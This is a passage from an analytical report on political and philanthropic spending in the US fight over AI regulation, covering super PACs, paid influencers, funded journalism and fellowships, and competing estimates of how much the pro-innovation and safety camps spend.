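A political committee must report the name of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year. Under a 1983 FEC opinion, it can leave out the firms that its main contractor hires if the contractor is a separate business, negotiated its contract at arm's length and expects to have other clients. The Campaign Legal Center argues that Summit Ridge and Lantern do not meet these conditions. It also points to the range of services they supposedly provided, which for Lantern included polling, television advertising, direct mail and payment processing. A company a few weeks old would be unlikely to do all of that itself.

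The payments are on the public record, but the claim that the companies exist to hide other firms is an inference, though a reasonable one. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the watchdog, suggested that the real contractors may not want their names in the filings. Their names matter partly because a consultant who works for both a candidate and a super PAC could help the two coordinate illegally.

Leading the Future told Wired that its tactics were legal, and the FEC might agree. In 2022 three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint about another committee. They thought a committee had to name the final recipient of its money only if the first recipient merely passed the money on. The Campaign Legal Center disputes that reading of the law, and litigation over the dismissal was continuing when it filed its new complaint. The public record doesn't show whether Summit Ridge or Lantern has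 any staff, so it isn't enough to establish whether they did real work.

The FEC is unlikely to rule soon. NOTUS reported in May that the agency had gone more than a year without the four commissioners it needs to open investigations or impose penalties. It still lacked them in October.

Leading the Future's main committee may do something similar. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, found that the committee paid its communications and strategy consultants through a company called Prusik Partners.

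By contrast, the super PACs' donors are among the best documented in the dispute, though their gifts are easy to misread. The complaint lists $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz as well as $25 million from each of its founders. These entries probably count the same money twice, because with the Brockmans' $25 million they would total $125 million, and the network's super PACs had raised only $75.8 million by mid-2026.

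The Campaign Legal Center wants stricter election rules. It isn't an ally of the safety side, and it counts Anthropic among the companies buying influence. The Intercept, which published Sledge's analysis, disclosed that it is suing OpenAI for using copyrighted articles.

### Payments to influencers

Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit, doesn't disclose its donors. In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals, such as $5,000 for a TikTok video, to spread the group's warnings about Chinese AI. According to *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post on the coverage, Lorenz learned of the campaign because one agency, SM4, pitched it to her. An SM4 employee said the aim was to present China's progress in AI as a danger to Americans.

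A direct offer to a reporter is strong evidence that the campaign existed, but it doesn't show how many influencers accepted or whether they told their followers. Wired is a commercial magazine owned by Condé Nast.

The evidence for a second set of campaigns is less direct but covers far more posts. Philip Dowdell's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published by Model Republic in November, identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to promote mostly pro-industry articles. Their shortened links passed through the same tracking address before reaching the articles. Many led to pages whose web addresses named Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company, as the source of the visit. According to its archived terms from 2023, the company pays creators for the clicks and sign-ups it tracks.

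This is good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but much weaker evidence about who hired the company, which has many clients and declined to comment. One post was labelled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. Others promoted Nvidia's interests, but that doesn't show that Nvidia paid for them. Dowdell found at least two dozen AI campaigns, three of which promoted articles that were cautious about AI or favoured safety measures.

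Most of the posts didn't disclose that they were paid for. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) explains that this is common in American politics. California's campaign regulator, for example, investigated posts by influencers who hadn't disclosed that Tom Steyer's campaign for governor had paid them, but closed the case without fines.

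Safety groups also pay video makers. ControlAI, for example, sponsored an episode of SciShow. Sponsorship isn't wrong if viewers know about it.

Model Republic isn't neutral, because its publisher, the Midas Project, is an advocacy group that criticises AI companies and supports stronger oversight. But Dowdell published his data, so others can check the links.

### Innovation Council Action

Innovation Council Action launched in March 2026 and pledged to spend $100 million on the midterms in support of the Trump administration's approach to AI. Its public leader is Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, but its donors are unknown. The pledged money never appeared. The group set up a political committee but dissolved it before it raised or spent anything.

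The best evidence about who is behind the group is a company filing in Utah that names three directors, as Hashim (2026) reported in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*. Mark Woolway and Brian Murray are the president and chief operating officer of Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm founded by the Trump adviser David Sacks. The third, Chris Applegate, appears to be a fundraiser for Vice President JD Vance.

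Craft replied that it "is not a donor or involved in the group" and that its employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. The filing doesn't contradict that, since it shows who governs the group but not who funds it. Sacks endorsed the group publicly, but that doesn't show that he gave it money. Innovation Council Action and the White House did not respond to Hashim.

Hashim's outlet, Transformer, is published by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that takes money from Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Transformer also counted the American Edge Project's AI advertisements and runs the most quoted tracker of AI election spending. Transformer's funding is little reason to doubt the Utah story, because the directors' names are in a public filing and Craft didn't dispute them.

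A study of social media posts offers a broader but weaker case against the group. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a thread that drew at least 173 million views and weeks of news coverage about the dangers of AI. A backlash against safety advocates followed. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X. He sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many AI safety donors come from it.)

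All nine kinds of post became more common immediately after Coxon resigned. Johnston attributed much of the activity to overlapping accounts connected to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. He also found frequent critics with no known industry ties.

The study shows that these organisations promoted similar attacks at the same time. But a resignation that dominated the news would have produced a spike in attacks even if nobody had coordinated. Johnston also chose accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so his sample can't show what share of all criticism of AI safety came from people with industry ties. The study also doesn't show that anyone received money for a post.

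Johnston runs the Midas Project, so he has a side in the argument he was studying. His findings also depend more on judgment than Dowdell's findings from the tracking links, because he had to decide which posts counted as attacks and which accounts had ties to the industry. He acknowledged that safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism too.

Dowdell later found another possible connection between Innovation Council Action and paid promotion. Several of the Urban Legend campaigns promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, the group's senior policy adviser. This suggests the group may have been the client, but someone else could also have had reasons to pay for promoting his articles.

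### Public First Action's other donors

Public First Action, like Build American AI, can keep its donors anonymous. Its super PACs must disclose theirs, and Dario Amodei's $1 million gift to one of them was in the news by mid-July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Anthropic announced its own gifts to Public First Action, but the donors of about $30 million more remain unnamed.

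The law on social welfare nonprofits is enough to establish this complaint. It doesn't prove anything improper about the donors, who may be Anthropic employees, philanthropists or people with no connection to AI. But a group that warns voters about the industry's money should expect them to ask where its own funding comes from.

Public First's spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, told Sledge that "Leading the Future is going dark". That may be a fair criticism of its rival, but it doesn't identify Public First Action's other donors.

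The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, made one of the sharpest attacks on Anthropic's political money. It shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which a former chief of staff to President Trump oversees. The New York Post publicised the Bull Moose report in an article about hidden money. One of its main sources was Nathan Leamer, whom it quoted on the "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". Leamer directs Build American AI, whose own donors are hidden, and *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* noted that the article didn't say who funds the group.

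### Horizon fellows in Congress

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology experts in government, has drawn complaints about influence over the people who write laws. In 2023 a Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Horizon was paying the salaries of fellows in congressional offices, including those of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, three senators leading work on AI legislation. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows in 2022.

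Federal law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, but Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had financial and personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought paying through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide those ties and called for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from".

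Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. A spokesperson for Heinrich said senior aides always supervised the senator's fellow.

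The evidence on screening is mixed. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks. It also said it valued ideological diversity and did not expect fellows to hold any particular worldview.

Politico relied on interviews, documents and Horizon's own website, which identified fellows and where they worked. The arrangement was therefore fairly easy to discover, but a member of the public reading a senator's bill would have had no reason to look for it. Levine wouldn't say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on the fellows since the first $3 million, and Zwetsloot didn't say how much of Horizon's budget still came from the group.

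A leaked email in the same investigation is better evidence of deliberate secrecy. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, sent several people a proposal for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". That month, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for research on AI risks. RAND confirmed the email's contents, said the proposal was not yet final, and denied that funders could influence its conclusions.

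Politico is a commercial outlet owned by the German publisher Axel Springer. Its findings describe Horizon in 2023, and some of the fellows and funding arrangements will have changed since.

### The Tarbell Center and the press

The Tarbell Center pays for journalism about AI. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) described it as close to the AI safety movement. The center plans to distribute at least $10 million to newsrooms and media projects by the end of 2027 (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). The first grants include $480,000 for an NPR podcast and $250,000 for a second NPR project (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*).

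Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* calls Tarbell an "influence operation" that pays an average of more than $7,600 for each story it funds and places fellows in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, NBC News and the Guardian. The article traces much of Tarbell's money to Dustin Moskovitz through Coefficient Giving.

Tarbell says that donors are not involved in the journalism, that an independent panel scores applications, and that its staff don't see stories before publication. Dossier replies that choosing which proposals to fund is a form of editorial power, and that Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree. This is its best argument, because a funder could change the balance of coverage without altering a word, by making some kinds of story cheaper for newsrooms to produce.

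But Dossier offers no example of a story that the money distorted, and acknowledges that there is no public memo giving reporters orders. It also claims that readers have "no way of knowing" about the funding, although its first paragraph quotes the credit to Tarbell at the end of such stories. A fairer complaint is that the credit doesn't name Tarbell's donors, so a reader would have to look further to find Coefficient Giving.

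Dossier is the newsletter of Jordan Schachtel, who advises Innovation Council Action. The article doesn't mention that connection, though Schachtel may have written it before he began advising the group.

Newsrooms take money from the industry too. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, calculated that OpenAI had given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over the past few years. That is two and a half times what Tarbell has pledged, although Tarbell's grants specifically pay for coverage of AI and so could affect that coverage more directly. Tofel disclosed occasional consulting work for two organisations that distribute some of OpenAI's money.

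### Evaluators and the companies they rate

Some supposedly independent evaluators of AI companies depend on funding from investors in those companies. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in a newsletter about the AI industry, gives the example of SaferAI, which scores companies on their safety practices. SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and has commented on its rating method. The article says that SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy and that it consistently ranks Anthropic first.

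Anthropic may deserve first place. SaferAI publishes its method and has lowered the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. (The article calls this three downgrades, but the scores show two.) An evaluator trying to please Tallinn would probably have been gentler. Still, SaferAI should disclose in the rating itself that the rating's main funder invested in the top-ranked company.

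METR, which tests advanced models before release, has reduced its dependence on the usual AI safety donors by finding others outside that network. But it also depends on AI companies for access to their unreleased models, and the companies can withdraw that access at any time.

The article includes no response from SaferAI. It uses the same figure, $336 million, for both Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety since 2017 and its spending on all causes since 2011. The second can't be right, since Coefficient has given about $7 billion in total. The ties between Tallinn, Anthropic and SaferAI don't depend on that figure.

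### The four questions applied

| Organisation | Donor named? | Amount given? | Purpose stated? | Audience told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's super PACs | Yes | Yes | Yes, by candidate, though not the final contractors | Advertisements name the committee, not its donors |
| Build American AI | No | No | Only in general terms | At least one paid post named the group |
| Innovation Council Action | No | No | Only in general terms | No |
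| American Edge Project | Facebook, for the early years | Yearly totals | Only in general terms | Not in its advertisements |
| Chamber of Progress | Yes, its corporate partners | No | Only in general terms | It calls itself an industry coalition |
| Public First Action | Anthropic only | Anthropic's $40m | Yes, for Anthropic's gift | Not about its unnamed donors |
| Horizon (in 2023) | Yes, its first funder | First grant only | Yes, fellowships | On its website |
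| Tarbell Center | Yes, its main funders | Some, in donors' grant lists | Yes, AI journalism | Stories name Tarbell, not its donors |

Most of the differences in the table follow from legal form. The safety philanthropies and the Koch foundations are grant-makers, and both publish their grants. Innovation Council Action is a campaign group, so it is fairly compared with Public First Action, not with the safety philanthropies. Neither campaign group has named all its donors.

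Anthropic chose to disclose its donation to Public First Action, but no donor to Innovation Council Action has publicly identified itself. The safety philanthropies also publish lists of their grants. These disclosures make the safety side's money easier to trace and therefore easier to attack.

Most of the evidence of undisclosed payments to influencers concerns the pro-innovation side. That could partly reflect who has looked, since the most detailed search was by the Midas Project and examined one right-wing marketing company. The safety side's weakness is that it funds people the public expects to be neutral, such as reporters, evaluators and congressional staff. Pro-innovation donors similarly fund think tanks, but fewer people would assume a think tank is neutral.

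## Rival totals and which side has more money

Published totals for the safety side's money range from $1 billion to more than $43 billion, while totals for the AI industry's political money range from $60 million to $237 million. The safety totals are many times larger, but they cover years of philanthropy and gifts that donors have only promised, whereas the industry totals cover a single election. Most of the people who produced these totals also wanted to show that one group or another had too much money.

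### Totals for safety money

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". His source was Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years documenting and criticising groups that warn of AI catastrophe. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports Weiss-Blatt's estimate that a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, had put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing existential risk from AI.

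Weiss-Blatt explained the sum in a post on X, which the link collection *Test Information Space* preserves. Two earlier summaries of public data had given totals of $500 million and $883 million. Both left out $665 million that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had received, so she added it and got roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. FLI's $665 million makes up 57 per cent of the lower total and 43 per cent of the higher one. FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, and at that rate the money would last 14 years. Her totals were a fair estimate of what donors had given, but much of the money was still unspent.

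Sacks called this "propaganda money", although Weiss-Blatt's own map of the field includes university laboratories as well as campaign groups. He cited a poll as evidence that the money had worked. In it, 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the poll can't show what caused the gap. Sacks also had a stake in the argument because he had founded a venture capital firm and advocated light regulation.

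Sacks's main error was about what the money paid for. His $1 billion was a reasonable figure for safety philanthropy as a whole. Coefficient Giving alone committed $519 million to AI in 2024 and 2025 and expected to commit over $1 billion more in 2026.

Weiss-Blatt published a much larger total, $2.879 billion, in October 2026. It combines past grants, transfers between affiliated organisations and more than $1 billion of projected giving. Without the projection, the total is less than $1.9 billion. Removing the transfers would lower it further. Buterin's gift, for example, appears to have passed through the Lightcone Foundation to FLI and on to FLI's grantees, so counting every step would include some of the money three times.

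The largest total comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, a spring 2026 report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group. It claims that donors linked to effective altruism and Anthropic have "deployed" $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. Two thirds of the $5.9 billion comes from Coefficient, but that $3.9 billion covers its grants for all causes, and Coefficient is also a major funder of global health and animal welfare. Its AI commitments for 2024 and 2025 equal only 13 per cent of the $3.9 billion, though earlier AI grants would raise the share. The report greatly overstates how much of Coefficient's giving concerns AI, even while undercounting the total, which Smith put at $7 billion.

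The $37.8 billion appears to be mainly Anthropic's founders' promise to give away 80 per cent of their shares, though not necessarily to AI safety. The promised shares were worth $112 billion at Anthropic's November share price, so a new edition of the report could triple its headline figure even if no one had donated any more money.

Bull Moose also counts more than $611 million of political giving, 99.8 per cent of it to Democrats. It attributes $135 million of this to Moskovitz, and the other funders it lists include the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings. People give to a party for many reasons, and the partisan split describes the campaign for AI safeguards poorly. If the remaining 0.2 per cent went to Republicans, they received about $1.2 million, while Public First's Republican arm alone has since spent $7.9 million.

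*The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* pointed out that the New York Post made the numbers more misleading by presenting the $5.9 billion as what "doomers" had spent. The Bull Moose Project wants Congress to override state AI laws, and its report ends by calling for "aggressive federal preemption".

### Totals for industry money

Safety advocates prefer to compare the $105 million that eleven technology companies spent on federal lobbying in 2025 with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's $310,000. The comparison appears in *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that urges donors to give to lobbying groups. Both figures are plausible, but the comparison is between eleven companies' lobbying on every subject and one small group's lobbying on AI.

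The post itself gives evidence that the safety side isn't poor. It lists recent grants of more than $30 million to the research nonprofit FAR.AI, $36.6 million to Redwood Research, $25.6 million to the training group BlueDot Impact and nearly $40 million to the fellowship programme MATS. These grants total about $132 million, more than all eleven companies spent on lobbying. The post also reports that Coefficient gave $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a lobbying group, in August 2024, almost ten times the $310,000.

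These figures are consistent with the post's argument that safety donors pay for research and neglect politics. The post is less reliable on how badly they neglect politics. It counts only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient listed for 2025, but a commenter named five more recipients of over $1 million each, including the Center for a New American Security and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism.

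The post also cites almost $92 million that lobbying firms earned from AI issues in the first nine months of 2025. The disclosure form has no AI category, as Public Citizen explained, so the figure probably includes the full value of contracts that also covered other topics. Some of the firms' clients want more rules for AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America, whose members stand to lose from AI, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government.

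The best-known figure for election money is $180 million, from the Campaign Legal Center. The Center counts OpenAI and Anthropic together as "Big AI", which fits its aim of ending unlimited political spending by companies and billionaires, whatever policy they support. Comparing the two camps requires subtracting Anthropic's $40 million, which leaves about $140 million for the pro-innovation side, much of it in Meta's committees.

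Other counts of the same election differ widely. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026) found $60 million in contributions from the technology and AI sector, but its data stopped in March. The Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) found that 17 committees had raised $237 million by 12 June and spent less than a quarter of it. Both organisations campaign against corporate power. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, put the combined spending of cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million. Cryptocurrency accounted for $170 million, leaving about $80 million for AI super PACs on both sides of the regulation debate.

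### Rules for a fair comparison

A fair comparison should cover the same activity over the same period on both sides. It should compare eleven companies' lobbying with all the safety groups' lobbying, not ten years of research grants with one year of advertising. It should also count only work on AI. When a group works on many subjects and received general support, this means assuming what share of the money went to AI, and a low and a high figure are more honest than a single guess.

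Comparisons should use money spent rather than money pledged. Coefficient committed $68 million to Epoch AI over three years, but Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists $22.7 million for October 2026, a third of that amount. Fundraising announcements by political groups need the same caution. Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but its super PAC reported raising only $50.1 million that year, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

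Finally, totals should count money transferred between affiliated committees only once. By the end of September, Public First's three super PACs had reported raising $20.7 million, $8.4 million and $4.9 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Those figures add up to $34.1 million, but one PAC had passed $4.4 million of that to the other two, so the network raised $29.7 million. Leading the Future's lead committee likewise sent $10 million to each of its two arms in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

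No one can follow all these rules at once with the available records, because the latest tax returns cover different years and the largest gifts to advocacy groups came in 2026, after the periods most of those returns cover.

### The comparison by activity

| Activity | Pro-innovation side | Safety side without Anthropic | Anthropic | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal elections, 2025–26 | $37.6m | $26.4m–$44.4m | None, by the terms of its gifts | State races since June |
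| Federal lobbying, 2025 | $13m–$51m | $0.4m–$1.5m | $3.7m | Trade associations; share spent on AI |
| Advocacy nonprofits, 2024–26 | $4m–$62m | $3m–$15m | $40m given | What Public First Action has spent |
| Think tanks, 2024–25 | $3m–$12m | $2m–$7m or more | Unknown | Coefficient's policy grants |
| Research and training, 2025 | No comparable giving | $115m–$379m | Not counted | Timing of payments |

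The election figures are the most reliable. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* page gives $37.6 million for the whole network, including a committee, started late, for candidates who support data centres. On the safety side, the lower figure covers Public First's two spending arms up to 1 December, and the higher one is Transformer's November total, which also includes the populist groups and other allies.

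The pro-innovation lobbying range covers the ten companies other than Anthropic in the reconstructed total of about $103 million. It includes all of OpenAI's $3 million and between 10 and 50 per cent of what the other nine spent. The 50 per cent upper limit is generous, since most lobbyists who mention AI presumably work on other subjects too. The low end of the safety range is the amount two groups are known to have reported, and the high end is a full-year estimate for three groups. The $3.7 million figure for Anthropic is based on the assumption that the company spent as much in the first half of 2025 as in the second.

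The advocacy row depends most on guesswork. The low figure for the pro-innovation side assumes that a tenth of the spending by the American Edge Project and Chamber of Progress concerned AI, and adds $0.2 million for Americans for Prosperity (AFP). The high figure includes all of American Edge's $28.2 million, half of Chamber of Progress's budget, $20.1 million for AFP and the $10 million campaign that Build American AI announced. The low figure for the safety side is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants to four advocacy groups, minus the lobbying already counted. The high figure adds the fund's grants to other groups that work partly on US policy, and FLI's spending on media and outreach.

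The think tank figures are too uncertain to show which side has more money. The low pro-innovation figure is almost entirely the Abundance Institute's funding. The high one also includes the $6.2 million that the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) received from industry and investors, although FAI takes no position on state AI laws. The safety side's range is based on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's policy research grants and the five Coefficient grants that the forum commenter named. Even at the high end, the safety side would draw level with another $5 million, which is less than 1.5 per cent of Coefficient's AI commitments for 2025.

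In research, by contrast, the safety side leads by a very wide margin. The high figure counts the full value of Coefficient's 2025 commitments, except those five grants, plus the Survival and Flourishing Fund's remaining grants and Schmidt Sciences' first 27 projects. The low figure assumes that Coefficient pays its commitments over three years, and it excludes the other funders. AI companies also spend heavily on their own research, but they do it to develop products, so counting it as opposition to regulation would make the comparison meaningless.

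### Where Anthropic belongs

Leaving research aside, the pro-innovation side spent between $57 million and $163 million on the four activities meant to influence policy. The safety side spent between $31 million and $68 million, not counting Anthropic. Anthropic's $40 million in gifts and $3.7 million in lobbying are large enough to change which side spent more.

| Anthropic's money | Low count, pro-innovation v safety | High count, pro-innovation v safety |
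|---|---|---|
| On the safety side | $57m v $75m | $163m v $112m |
| On the industry side | $101m v $31m | $207m v $68m |
| Left out | $57m v $31m | $163m v $68m |

The pro-innovation side leads in five of the six cases. The safety side leads only if Anthropic counts as part of it and groups such as AFP and American Edge spent little of their money on AI. That case also assumes that Public First Action spent the whole $40 million. If it had spent only half, the pro-innovation side would be slightly ahead there too, at $57 million to $55 million.

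Pairing a low count for one side with a high count for the other widens the range of possible results. Excluding Anthropic, the safety side could still lead by $68 million to $57 million, but only if every doubtful figure were counted in its favour.

The best of the three treatments depends on the question. Anthropic belongs on the safety side when measuring the strength of the campaign for safeguards, because its gifts pay for that campaign. It belongs with the industry when measuring how much AI companies spend on politics. Issue One counts it with the industry, and Fortune (2026) reported that the group's total of $20 million in lobbying by 11 companies in early 2026 included Anthropic. Leaving Anthropic out is right only when judging what philanthropists and ordinary donors can do by themselves.

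A stricter critic might treat all of Public First as Anthropic's operation. Citation Needed's *Networks* page described Public First as "funded chiefly by" Anthropic and noted critics' suspicion that the network's policies would help the company's business. By that count, $64 million of the election spending came from industry networks and $18 million from everyone else.

Most of Public First Action's money has come from donors other than Anthropic, by the group's own figures. It said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given $20 million of that, about a quarter. Other donors had given about $60 million, twice their total from earlier that month, and most of them remain unnamed. Anthropic later gave another $20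 million, which brought its share to at most 40 per cent.

Some of those donors may work for Anthropic. The company's employees gave at least $3.2 million of the $4.9 million that Public First's lead super PAC had raised by September, according to Transformer's list of its top donors. Counting their money as industry money would barely change the totals. But if many of the unnamed donors were also employees, the critic's view would be much stronger.

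### The pro-innovation side's complaint

Leading the Future said in August 2025 that it was a response to a "vast force" trying to slow AI. A blunter version of this claim is that a few billionaires bought the movement for AI regulation. Both claims depend on several premises, some of which are true.

A few donors did give very large sums to AI safety. Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supplied most of Coefficient's money, and Buterin supplied most of FLI's. But the same objection applies to Leading the Future, because a married couple and two venture capitalists supplied $75 million of the $80.8 million its super PACs have raised.

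Most of the safety side's philanthropy pays for research and training, so it is wrong to treat the money as a political campaign, as the complaint does. Only one grant round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's, was detailed enough to sort, and between 10 and 34 per cent of it went towards influencing US policy. If those proportions held for all of Sacks's $1 billion, $100 million to $340 million would have gone to that purpose over many years. That is only a rough guide, because Coefficient may divide its grants quite differently.

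Nor was there any comparable election force when Leading the Future launched, since Public First came later.

The claim that donors manufactured public opposition is the weakest part of the argument. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about AI because of cheating, bias and jobs, rather than the extinction risks that billionaires discuss. That fits the results of November 2026, when voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. Coefficient's largest AI grants pay for laboratories and research institutes, which are unlikely to have caused local opposition to data centres. Safety groups may have made some people more worried, but much of the hostility to AI would probably exist without them.

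### The safety side's complaint

Safety advocates have said for years that industry outspends them. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, written by a self-described member of the safety community, argued that safety groups' spending on policy advocacy "pales in comparison" with that of technology companies. It was written before Leading the Future and Public First existed, when lobbying was a larger part of the contest.

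The complaint is still right about lobbying. Even on the low count, the ten companies spent more than eight times as much on AI lobbying as the highest estimate for the three safety groups. Counting Anthropic with the safety groups narrows the ratio to between two and three to one on the low count, but it is still about ten to one on the high count.

The complaint was also reasonable about elections when Anthropic made it in February 2026, because Leading the Future had already reported raising $50.1 million and Public First was just getting started. By November it was out of date. The pro-innovation side had spent $37.6 million on federal candidates, more than Public First but less than the other side's committees combined.

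Safety donors have plenty of money but have put most of it into charities rather than political groups, so the premise that the safety side loses because it lacks money is wrong. Anthropic's lobbying and the $80 million that Public First Action says it raised also contradict Steinhauser's claim that "all of the money" opposes regulation.

### Money still available

Leading the Future had just over $20 million in cash left to spend after the election. (Citation Needed's page lists $0, which doesn't fit its other figures and is probably an error.) Public First's three super PACs had less than $2 million at the end of September, but Public First Action had sent them only about $24 million by then. If Public First Action raised $100 million including Anthropic's second gift, as its figures imply, about $76 million had gone to other work or remained unspent. More than half of that $76 million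 came from Anthropic and can't be used on elections.

Leading the Future's announced total is roughly $60 million higher than the total in its super PACs' filings, and its nonprofit, Build American AI, may also hold some of that difference. Meta's committees for state elections had about another $66 million unspent in late June. The pro-innovation side therefore had more visible money for elections, though Meta's autumn spending could change that.

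In the longer run, the safety side's philanthropy could grow much faster than its political spending. Switching from charitable to political giving is expensive for individual donors because they lose the tax deduction. In the forum post's example, a donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity saves $341,250 in federal tax. For the same personal cost, the donor could give a lobbying group $658,750. Money already in a foundation is even harder to redirect to political spending.

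Even so, a small shift in giving from charities to lobbying groups would greatly increase the safety side's lobbying money. If new donors planned to give charities a tenth of what Coefficient committed to AI in 2025, but gave to lobbying groups instead at the same personal cost, those groups would receive about $23 million. That is 15 times the generous estimate of what the three safety groups spent on lobbying that year, and more than the low estimate of what the ten companies spent.

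Some of the new money from AI companies will not fund the campaign for AI safeguards. Anthropic has committed $200 million to work with the Gates Foundation and $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in nonprofits, according to The Next Web. Counting these commitments in the campaign's total would repeat Bull Moose's mistake of treating all charitable giving as spending on AI politics.

The companies can respond more quickly because they can pay for lobbying and super PACs directly from revenue, as Meta did when it put $65 million into two state committees. On present evidence, technology companies spend more on lobbying, and the safety side spends far more on research. The two sides spent nearly equal amounts on federal elections. It won't be clear which side spends more on advocacy groups and think tanks until Public First Action, American Edge and Coefficient disclose more about their spending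 on AI policy.
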